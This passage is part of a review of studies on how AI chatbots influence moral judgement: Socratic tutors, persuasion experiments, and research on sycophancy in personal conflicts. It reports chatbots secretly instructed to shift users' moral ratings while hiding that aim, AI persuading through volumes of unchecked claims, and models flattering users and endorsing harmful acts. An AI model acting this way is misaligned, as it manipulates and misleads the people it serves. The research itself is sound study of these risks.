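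*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* comes closer to measuring moral reasoning. In the study, 217 university students chose whether to program a self-driving car to swerve and sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, stay on course to protect the passenger, or leave the choice to chance. Each student decided alone and wrote down their reasons, discussed the problem by text for ten minutes in a group of three, and then decided alone again. Thirty-one groups had three students. In the others, GPT-5 was secretly the third member, acting as a supportive teammate in 29 groups and a contrarian one in 33.

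The researchers measured reasoning by the share of a student's claims that came with a reason or with a qualification such as "in some cases". This share averaged 86 per cent with the supportive AI, 77 per cent with the contrarian one and 76 per cent in the all-human groups. The supportive AI raised the share by an estimated 10 or so percentage points over the all-human groups, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1 to 18, so the true effect could be very small. The contrarian AI made no detectable difference.

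This result raises doubts about the Socratic proposal, because it was the contrarian AI that questioned assumptions and raised alternatives, as Socrates did. Perhaps people explain themselves more fully to a friendly stranger, in which case the coldness Lara recommends would lead them to explain less. But neither version was a tutor, and the score measures only whether students gave reasons, not whether the reasons were good.

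The students' decisions afterwards are better evidence of learning, because they made them without the AI. About a fifth changed their choice. The three kinds of group did not differ reliably in how many students did so, or in the complexity of the reasons students wrote afterwards, which measures how many moral considerations someone raises and how well they connect them. So the supportive AI improved the discussion but did not measurably improve what students did alone a few minutes later. The students had only ten minutes of teaching, so this is weak evidence of what a year of it would do.

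None of these three studies shows that a Socratic tutor improves moral reasoning in an ethics course. A trial could test this by randomly assigning students to the tutor or to an ordinary seminar. Weeks later, all the students would answer a new dilemma without the program, and assessors would mark the answers without knowing who had used it. The trial should also test moral sensitivity, the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral issue. Lara and Deckers's design seems poorly suited to teaching this because the user has to bring the problem to the program, and a manager who sees nothing wrong with reading his employees' private messages won't start a conversation about it.

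### Tests on political questions

The largest tests of Socratic questioning concern political opinions. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments on deliberation.io, a platform for research on public debate, with 5,000 participants in total. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance. Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered a trial that matches these experiments in platform, topic and design, with planned samples of 1,500 and 4,000.

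In Braley's planned study, participants consider whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy firearms. Those in the Socratic group talk to a language model that mainly asks open questions about their position and gives no opinion. The comparison groups write a paragraph alone, discuss their feelings with a chatbot, use a chatbot that only corrects their grammar, or wait for two minutes. Everyone marks their position on a scale from −5 to +5. Human coders and a language model rate each person's argument for clarity, coherence and depth.

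In the first experiment, Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than writing alone, discussing feelings or correcting grammar. The second experiment, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification, compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction. People with extreme views again became more moderate, and they also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. With samples this large, even small shifts can be statistically significant, so the experiments are better evidence that opinions shifted than that the shifts were large.

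The transcripts suggest that participants moderated their views because they considered other perspectives more, not because of better arguments. Lara and Deckers had expected questioning to work by exposing errors of fact and logic. This effect seems closer to the cognitive empathy that Lara added to the design in 2021, though it occurred without virtual reality.

A month later only some of the effects had lasted, and there was little change on issues that participants hadn't discussed. A tutor should teach a skill that carries over from one issue to another, such as from abortion to voting rules, and there is little sign of that in these results. They don't rule it out, because someone may reason better about voting rules and keep the same opinion.

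Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* that the social benefits of arguing about politics with AI depend on how the dialogue is designed. It is therefore hard to predict what a particular chatbot will do just because it is called "Socratic".

### Whether moderation is improvement

A move towards the middle of a scale is easy to measure, but it is moral improvement only if the more moderate view is better. An American who demanded the immediate end of slavery in 1850 held an extreme position. A conversation that moved her from 5 to 3 on a scale from −5 to +5 would have counted as a success. Lara and Deckers could hardly call this enhancement, because they used slavery to show why moral progress needs dissent.

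The moderation that the experiments found is easier to defend, because it occurred mostly among people who had little confidence in their position at the start. Someone who marks 5 but isn't at all sure has overstated her view, and 3 describes it more accurately. Moving to 3 is therefore an improvement by the standard of consistency with one's own values, whichever side is right about abortion.

The effect was also concentrated among people who are easily influenced by political leaders and those who rarely talk to supporters of the other party. The chatbot may have made the second group explain their views to someone who didn't already agree, which they rarely have to do. The first group's response is more worrying. People who adopt a view because a politician holds it may drop it just as readily when a chatbot asks about it, without reasoning any better.

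Moderation has a separate value in public decisions, because citizens who must settle on one law need some willingness to compromise, even when one side is right. The donations across party lines are evidence of goodwill, whichever side is right. A council could therefore reasonably welcome the effect even if it did not impress an ethics teacher.

### How questions can steer

Some of Lara and Deckers's sample questions are really statements. "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" implies that the user is wrong. "Do you know that this is not a common value?" encourages her to side with the majority, but the majority can be wrong, as it was when few people opposed slavery. They also want the program to look for one ultimate criterion behind all of a user's judgements. If she defends one act because it makes people happy and another because it respects someone's rights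 whatever the effect on happiness, the program should ask her for a higher principle that reconciles the two. The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that there are several basic duties and no formula for ranking them. A follower of Ross would always fail this test, so it favours some moral theories over others.

A tutor can bias a conversation even if each of its questions is fair. Suppose the daughter has three reasons for moving her father and three against, and on average one reason in three fails under close questioning. If the tutor questions the reasons on both sides, she is left with about two on each. If it questions only the reasons for moving him, she is left with about two for and three against. The tutor has given no verdict and said nothing false, and she will probably believe she reached her conclusion by herself.

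That belief could give questions more influence than verdicts have. A user who reads "keep him at home" knows that the program recommends an option and can resist it. Lara and Deckers count it as an advantage that people will feel proud of decisions that are "completely theirs", and they expect dialogue with a computer to influence users more than any human advice. Both effects are good only if the questions are balanced. *Beyond argumentation* interprets participants' equal sense of agency in all conditions as a sign that the dialogue preserved their autonomy, but participants would report the same sense of agency if the questions had steered them without their noticing.

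Users have more protection against a biased questioner than against a biased adviser, because they can answer back and may notice where the conversation is heading as they do. Lara would also let them pause the dialogue and ask where its information comes from. Neither protection reveals questions that the program never asked. Testers could look for those by presenting the same dilemma twice, once for a daughter who wants her father to move and once for a daughter who wants him to stay, and comparing how many of her reasons the program challenges and how hard it presses. This matters beyond philosophy because city proceedings in Washington, D.C. began using the deliberation.io platform, including its Socratic dialogue, in July 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025).

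### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of moral deskilling, the loss of moral abilities through lack of practice. Lara and Deckers use her argument against machines that decide for people, saying that those who hand over their moral decisions may lose confidence in making them. They add Aristotle's point that understanding developed through practice is part of a good life, so losing it would matter even if the machines always decided well.

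A Socratic tutor should be the form of AI least likely to cause this, because the user does the reasoning. But the program asks the questions, so she only practises answering them. After years of use, she may be very good at defending her views when questioned, yet never examine them unless her phone prompts her. To prevent this, the program could gradually hand over the questioning until it has nothing to add. It might begin by asking the daughter what she means by "safe", and a few months later ask her which words in her argument need defining. A company that earns money from regular use would have little reason to build a tutor that its users stop needing.

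These experiments can't show whether AI causes deskilling, because deskilling would happen over time, and the longest follow-up lasted only a month and measured opinions, not skills. Degen and Asanov present their result as a challenge to the idea that AI causes deskilling, but people can feel that a tutor encourages independent thought and still become dependent on it. A better study would follow regular users for years and compare them with similar people who don't use such a tutor, on problems that both groups face without help.

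The risk may also depend on age. Rueda would be more protective of children, who are still developing their autonomy, although he thinks good tools could help them too. A child who has always had a program to ask the questions may never learn to ask them herself, whereas an adult who stops examining her own reasons has already learned how and might recover the habit.

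## Experiments on whether chatbots change moral judgements

The disputes over moral advisers and Socratic tutors depend partly on how people respond when a machine takes a moral position. Earlier experiments had found that people readily follow moral advice from AI programs that give no arguments. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in late 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They tried several wordings, and ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers on each side and showed each participant in an online experiment one of the six.

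Participants then judged a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, someone can stop the trolley by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor.

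Among participants told that the advice came from ChatGPT, 63 per cent of those who read advice in favour of the sacrifice thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25 per cent of those who read advice against it. The advice also changed judgements of the switch version. In both versions, its effect was almost the same whether or not participants knew it came from a chatbot, so telling people this seems to give them little protection from its influence.

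Participants also underestimated the influence. Eighty per cent said they would have made the same judgement without advice. But the judgements they said they would have made without it also differed according to the advice they had read. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have started with much the same views. The 80 per cent figure alone doesn't prove participants wrong, because the 38-point gap in the bridge version could arise if the advice changed the minds of only about one person in five.

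The experiment has two main weaknesses. The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could afterwards correctly identify both their adviser and its advice. People who didn't take in the advice were probably less affected by it, so the average effect across all 1,851 may be smaller. The experiment also had no group that judged the cases without advice.

### Advice without reasons

ChatGPT had given arguments for its verdicts, which might explain why the verdicts influenced people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested this by removing the argument from half of the answers. The table gives the percentage of the 1,269 participants who thought it right to push the stranger.

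| Source and form of the advice | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised not to | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77 | 23 | 54 |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| Moral advisor, verdict only | 78 | 19 | 59 |

Including an argument did not significantly change how likely people were to follow the advice from either source. Krügel and colleagues suggest that dilemmas are distressing, so people welcome any advice that offers a way out and find reasons afterwards. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice did rate it as more plausible when it came with an argument (4.3 against 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6).

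A more charitable explanation is that a bare verdict may be enough to remind people of an argument they already understand, since anyone can see the case for saving five lives and the case against killing a bystander. The results are consistent with both explanations. The experiment also used answers from December 2022, and ChatGPT later began to recognise the trolley problem and stopped taking sides on it.

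In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found in two studies with 1,925 participants that ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's, including on some decisions outside morality. Decisions based on negative emotions were harder to influence, which is surprising given how strongly advice affected judgements about the bridge version. People with a greater fear of being wrong were easier to influence, but trust in AI made no difference.

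### Chatbots with instructions to change people's views

The researchers in the trolley experiments hadn't told ChatGPT which side to take, but later researchers gave a chatbot a goal. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and in another, a judge takes a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. After each rating, the participants talked for five minutes with a chatbot built on Doubao, a language model from the Chinese company ByteDance, and then rated the act again.

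For four of the eight acts, the chatbot talked about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. For the other four, it tried to raise any rating below 5 and lower any rating above 5. Its instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and forbade it to reveal which way it was trying to move the rating.

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed. The researchers report effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of 1.576 towards strictness and 0.735 towards leniency. Cohen's *d* is the change in the average divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect.

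The raw ratings look less dramatic. Among the 26 people with both kinds of rating, the average for acts they had first judged mildly rose by 1.25 points, from 3.19 to 4.44, which is about a sixth of the length of the scale. The average for acts they had judged harshly fell by 0.39 points, from 7.49 to 7.10. The effect size for the rise, *d*, depends heavily on which standard deviation is used. It is 1.40 with the standard deviation of the first ratings and 0.77 with that of the later ratings. The 1.40 is larger partly because the researchers had already sorted the first ratings into those above and below 5, which reduced their spread.

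After two weeks *d* was above 1 in both directions. The researchers describe this as a strengthening, but the ratings had not changed significantly since the conversations. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. The researchers checked for such drift and found none within the five minutes, so the immediate effect looks real. But two weeks later, participants had also become more lenient about acts they had judged harshly and never discussed with the persuasive chatbot, so part of the lasting shift towards leniency may have been drift.

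The effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers was weak and inconsistent. There was a small overall shift straight after the conversations, but it had disappeared two weeks later. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, so the researchers infer that participants did not notice the manipulation. Asking participants directly whether they had noticed it would have been a better test.

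In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that argued from utilitarian principles and one that argued from deontological principles, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the models and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone once more.

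The researchers scored utilitarian and deontological tendencies separately. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to the better outcome, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten it does not, so both theories reject the act. A person's utilitarian score, *U*, is the share of harmful acts they reject in the second set minus the share they reject in the first. Their deontological score is the share they reject in the first set divided by 1 − *U*. Someone who rejects nine out of ten acts when the theories agree and five out of ten when they conflict has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.83.

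Each model moved people towards its own theory. Straight after the discussions, the two groups differed by a *d* of 0.90 on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.90 means that a random member of the deontological model's group would have a higher deontological score than a random member of the other group about 74% of the time. At 0.53, this falls to about 65%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may simply have remembered their answers.

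The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without AI. All participants also rated their intention to vote for 11 policies that the models had not been programmed to discuss, such as compulsory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The rise in deontological scores was associated with a lower intention to vote for every one, and the largest estimated effect, on free choice on abortion, was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The rise in utilitarian scores had no such association. These estimates are less secure than the shifts in scores, which can be attributed to the models because participants were randomly assigned. People with high deontological scores may differ from others in many ways, including religion, so the experiment does not establish that the change in scores caused the change in policy views.

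Age may also affect how easily people change their minds. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 to judge both trolley cases. They then showed each person a recorded GPT-4o argument against their decision. About 32 per cent changed sides on the switch and 37 per cent on the bridge. Older adults changed sides more often than younger adults (39 versus 23 per cent on the switch, 41 versus 32 per cent on the bridge), but the age difference fell just short of statistical significance. Older adults who changed sides on the bridge scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who did not. People who had found the original decision difficult were also more likely to change sides, while trust in AI again made no difference.

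Familiarity with the technology could explain some of the age difference, since 84 per cent of the younger group had used a language model before, compared with 12 per cent of the older group. The study also had no group that heard a counterargument from a person, or that judged the cases twice without hearing one. The experimenter reminded participants of their first answer and had them read the objection aloud, which may have suggested that the experimenter wanted a different answer. A single step on the six-point scale, from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate", counted as a reversal.

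### Live advice about real money

The participants described so far lost nothing by changing their minds. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) used real money. They entered people in a lottery for £97, asked how much of the prize they would give to a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, and promised to divide the money as the winner had decided. Before deciding, participants chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, chatted with another participant, or received no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

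People with an AI adviser gave £25.80 on average, people with a human adviser £28.30, and people without advice £30.40. None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers (*d* of about 0.9 on each).

The human advisers were a weak comparison group. They were untrained strangers who wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525. More than a third of the people who talked to a human adviser thought it was a machine. The ratings therefore show that people prefer an AI to an anonymous stranger, but not that they would prefer it to a friend or a priest.

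The reported statistics also don't rule out an effect of AI advice on giving. Compared with no advice, the true effect could be anywhere from a cut of about £10, a third of the average donation, to a rise of about £1.

The differences may be small partly because the AI mostly went along with what people already wanted. In the conversations, 87 per cent of the AI advisers affirmed what the user planned to do, compared with 47 per cent of the human advisers. When the AI suggested a sum, the average was about £37, compared with £36 for the human advisers. But when the researchers asked the same model directly, without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials.

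### AI against debaters and fundraisers

An AI instructed to raise money can persuade people to give more to charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026, later revised) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the fourth, participants talked by text with an AI or a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

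The other three experiments were about British policies, not moral dilemmas. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI models moved people about 14 points further than a neutral conversation did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points further, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and prepared for hours. Giving the debaters a tool to practise against the AI did not significantly improve their results.

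The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

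Most of the influence faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. These results are consistent with the suggestion in *Brief chatbot interactions* that influence from AI may outlast influence from people, but they give no reason to expect AI's influence to grow over time.

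### Why some conversations moved people and others did not

These results can all be true, because the experiments measured different things and gave the AI different goals. Most measured what people said about imaginary cases or public policies. Someone may sincerely come to think that people should be more generous but still not give an extra £20 to charity, because donating costs money.

The direction of the advice matters too. In every experiment where AI clearly changed people's judgements, the researchers had decided which view it would favour. They had picked answers on one side, instructed the chatbot to persuade, or shown an argument against the participant's own view. Maier and colleagues, by contrast, told ChatGPT only what the decision was and asked it to stay on topic. A chatbot that mostly supports each user's plan won't change the average judgement much, however highly people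 rate it.

The fundraising experiment suggests that the more important difference is whether the AI has a goal, since an AI with a goal changed what people did with real money. But the stake was only £1, and people might be more careful with £97. A clearer test would offer everyone the same prize and randomly assign them to a chatbot that gives ordinary advice or one that argues for a larger gift.

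If the direction a chatbot is given matters most, its moral influence depends heavily on instructions its users usually cannot see. The same model could give harmless advice in one app and be effective at persuading users in another.

### Persuasion and education

An experiment can show that a chatbot changes people's moral views without showing whether it improves them. Krügel and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ChatGPT "corrupts" its users' judgement, because it gave contradictory advice and people followed it anyway. If only one answer to a dilemma is right, an adviser that gives both answers is unreliable. But a user who moved from the wrong answer to the right one would still have a better view, even if she understood no better why it was right.

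A change of view improves someone's moral judgement only if the reasons for it are good and she can assess them. Unlike someone who only wants to persuade her, a teacher wants her to change her mind when the argument is good but not when it is bad.

By this standard, the experiments show much more persuasion than education. The Hong Kong chatbot chose which way to argue based only on a participant's first rating, so it would have told one participant that hitting the sleepy pupil was worse than they thought and another that it was less bad. Lyu and colleagues' models drew people towards opposing theories with similar success. In the second trolley experiment, advice without reasons was no less influential than advice with them.

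That doesn't make every such conversation manipulative. Utilitarian and deontological arguments are both worth knowing, and someone who hears one for the first time learns something even if she rejects it. Lyu and colleagues' participants had about two and a half exchanges on each dilemma in the first experiment. Some could perhaps have defended their new views well, but the scores measure only which acts they rejected, not whether they could explain why.

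Suppose the daughter deciding about her father's care consults a chatbot run by a care-home company. It could present 37 factual claims about falls, staffing and costs in 15 minutes. She might book a place, and her father might even be happy there. But she could not have checked so many claims in that time, and false ones might have convinced her just as well. A chatbot that gave her three claims with their sources, and time to read them, would probably be less likely to change her mind, but if it did, she could better explain the decision to her brother.

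Persuasion can still do good. The fundraising chatbot brought in more money for children, and facts about what a donation achieves can be good reasons to give. The conversations improved people's conduct, at least on the day, but that doesn't show whether they also taught anyone to think better about giving.

Researchers could test whether a chatbot educates people by having it give each person, at random, either a sound or a flawed argument for the same conclusion. If people are assessing the reasons, those given the sound argument should change their judgements more. A delayed test like the one for Socratic tutors could then show whether people can still assess reasons without the AI.

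## Flattering advice in personal conflicts

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user regardless of the merits. In the charity experiment, ChatGPT mostly supported whatever its users already planned to give, which did no obvious harm. Sycophancy matters more when someone describes a quarrel, because the other person isn't there to give their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 26 March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots side with the user and how this affects the user's willingness to make amends.

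Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, outlook or self-image. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" flatters them even though it contradicts them. Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether a model would accept a false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France.

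### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers gave 11 language models 3,027 requests for personal advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions. They also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had decided against the poster in all 2,000.

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a post by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins "unfortunate".

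Cheng and colleagues measure the action endorsement rate, which is the percentage of replies that affirm what the user did or plans to do, counting only replies that explicitly affirm or reject it. For the advice requests, the human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, and 39 per cent of them affirmed the user's action.

The headline finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. People affirmed the user's actions in 39 per cent of the advice requests, and a chart in the paper shows that the models' rates were on average 48 points higher, or about 87 per cent. A 49 per cent increase on the human rate would be only 58 per cent. Jason Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the study, also reads the figure as percentage points and puts the most flattering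 model at 94 per cent.

The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of the Reddit posts. They also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions, which included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

These rates leave out every reply that took no clear position. On the advice requests, only 885 of the typical model's 3,027 replies counted. If 87 per cent of those were affirming, about a quarter of all its replies explicitly affirmed the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the paper's preprint that the gap between models and people remains under other ways of counting. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reader picked at random would sometimes have disagreed with that majority. The 51 per cent therefore shows that the models often contradict a crowd, but not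 how much more lenient they are than an ordinary person.

### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues tested how this flattery affects people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong, and then wrote a message to the other person. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

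In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The conflict had to closely resemble one of four situations, such as excluding someone or interfering in another person's business. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

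Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right their behaviour had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The average of these three ratings measured their willingness to repair the relationship. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering reply compared with the critical one, in points on the seven-point scales.

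| | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Flattery had the smallest effects when people discussed their own lives. It raised their belief that they were right by about 25 per cent and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by about 10 per cent, compared with 62 and 28 per cent in the experiment that varied the tone. People probably hold firmer views about a quarrel they lived through than about one they have just read about. Even so, a one-point shift after a single short chat is substantial.

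Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more, rating its competence 8 per cent higher and its integrity 9 per cent higher in the live chat. Many called flattering models "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that varied the source, participants who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected. Participants trusted the reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

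The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this gave users less reason to think about it, which could explain why they became less willing to apologise.

### Flattery compared with what?

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. A chatbot that calls someone unreasonable may prompt her to offer an apology she would not otherwise have considered. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

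Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. The neutral chatbot drafted a reply, and a second step removed any approving language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This weakens the case that flattery itself distorts judgement, though the study measured different outcomes, and users may have sensed some approval in the neutral chatbot's replies too.

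Another limitation of the live chat is that nobody judged who had been at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous ones. Some participants may have been right, and the chatbot that called their behaviour unacceptable would have given them the worse advice. Each version of the chatbot had a verdict fixed before the participant described the conflict. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a chatbot can influence people. The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery influences them for the worse, because those disputes at least had a crowd's verdict to compare with.

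### Why good advice may lose in the market

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to fix the problem, partly because of how models are trained. Developers adjust their models to produce answers that people rate highly. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user's view, according to Centrum.cz's *„No přesně!“ Proč AI nadšeně souhlasí*, a Czech news article. Training on such ratings therefore teaches models to agree with users.

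A hypothetical example shows how this can favour bad advice. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot on 1,000 users who describe a quarrel, 600 of whom were mostly at fault. Users approve of the reply 80 per cent of the time if it says they were right and 50 per cent of the time if it says they were wrong. A version that always sides with the user gets 800 approvals. A version that always judges correctly gets 620, of which 320 come from the 400 users who were right and 300 from the rest. The first version looks better to the company, even though it misjudged 600 quarrels, because the company has no data on who was at fault or whether anyone apologised afterwards.

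In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. According to Centrum.cz, OpenAI later found that an extra training signal based on users' ratings had contributed to the problem.

Product decisions can have the same effect, since people return to a chatbot they like. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then asked which they most wanted to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6 per cent of the time. Those who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that its advice was more useful. Many users would therefore choose flattery if they were offered a choice of styles.

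The argument has gaps. Nearly half of those 500 people chose something else. In the data behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), how much people liked a chatbot was almost unrelated to how sycophantic they found it overall. They liked it more if it seemed excited and less if it seemed obsequious. People may enjoy flattery mainly when they don't recognise it, which would give companies a reason to make it subtler as well as a reason to remove it. Researchers are also still investigating how much of the sycophancy is due to ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares sycophancy at different stages of training, and its title suggests another cause.

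### Friends flatter too

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded to the study in a letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, published in July 2026. Meng accepts that training on users' preferences predictably produces sycophancy, but questions the study's human baseline. Popular online comments and expert answers may not resemble what people say to each other in real life, where humans are "also likely to behave sycophantically" (Meng, quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Friends have more reason to be kind than strangers on Reddit do.

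Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. They chose third parties with no stake in the conflict because people often treat chatbots as neutral and objective. The results also held with judgements from paid online workers. They leave open whether a comparison with close friends would widen or narrow the gap. A neutral third party seems a good baseline for the daughter who asks a chatbot whether she is treating her brother fairly, since she wants an outside view, but a weaker one for someone who only wants to be heard after a bad day.

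Meng also warns that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people rated the flattering chatbot higher than the neutral one on emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and on making them feel valued (*d* = 0.73). Supportive advice is also sometimes correct. For example, a woman who blames herself for her partner's violence needs to hear that she is not at fault, and a chatbot trained to find fault with every user would harm her.

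But a chatbot can support someone without endorsing what they did. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone, warm and machine-like replies with the same verdict had much the same effect on participants' judgement. A chatbot could therefore tell a user kindly that they owe someone an apology. Developers may find this hard to achieve, because Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can itself make them more sycophantic.

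The benefits of support also seem to end with the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered users became no more intellectually humble, felt no better understood by other people, and were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). By the end, the flattered users were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

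### From intentions to conduct

Nobody in these experiments checked whether participants later apologised. People apologise less often than they say they should, so a half-point drop in willingness could mean many fewer apologies or almost no change. Cheng and colleagues came closest to measuring conduct when they had participants write messages to the other person. About 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one. Writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, but it is still easy when the recipient is imaginary.

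Other evidence on whether people act on AI advice is mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. It also cites a finding by Landes and colleagues that people seldom adopt moral advice when the AI justifies it badly. In the trolley experiments, by contrast, verdicts without reasons worked as well as arguments. In the three-week trial, flattered users reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice, but they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. A better test would be to ask the other person in each quarrel, some weeks later, whether the user had apologized.

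### Newer models

Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025. The newest was GPT-5, and older ones included Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates of 51 and 87 per cent may not describe what users get now. The results of the experiments on people are less likely to be out of date, because a flattering reply should have much the same effect whichever model writes it.

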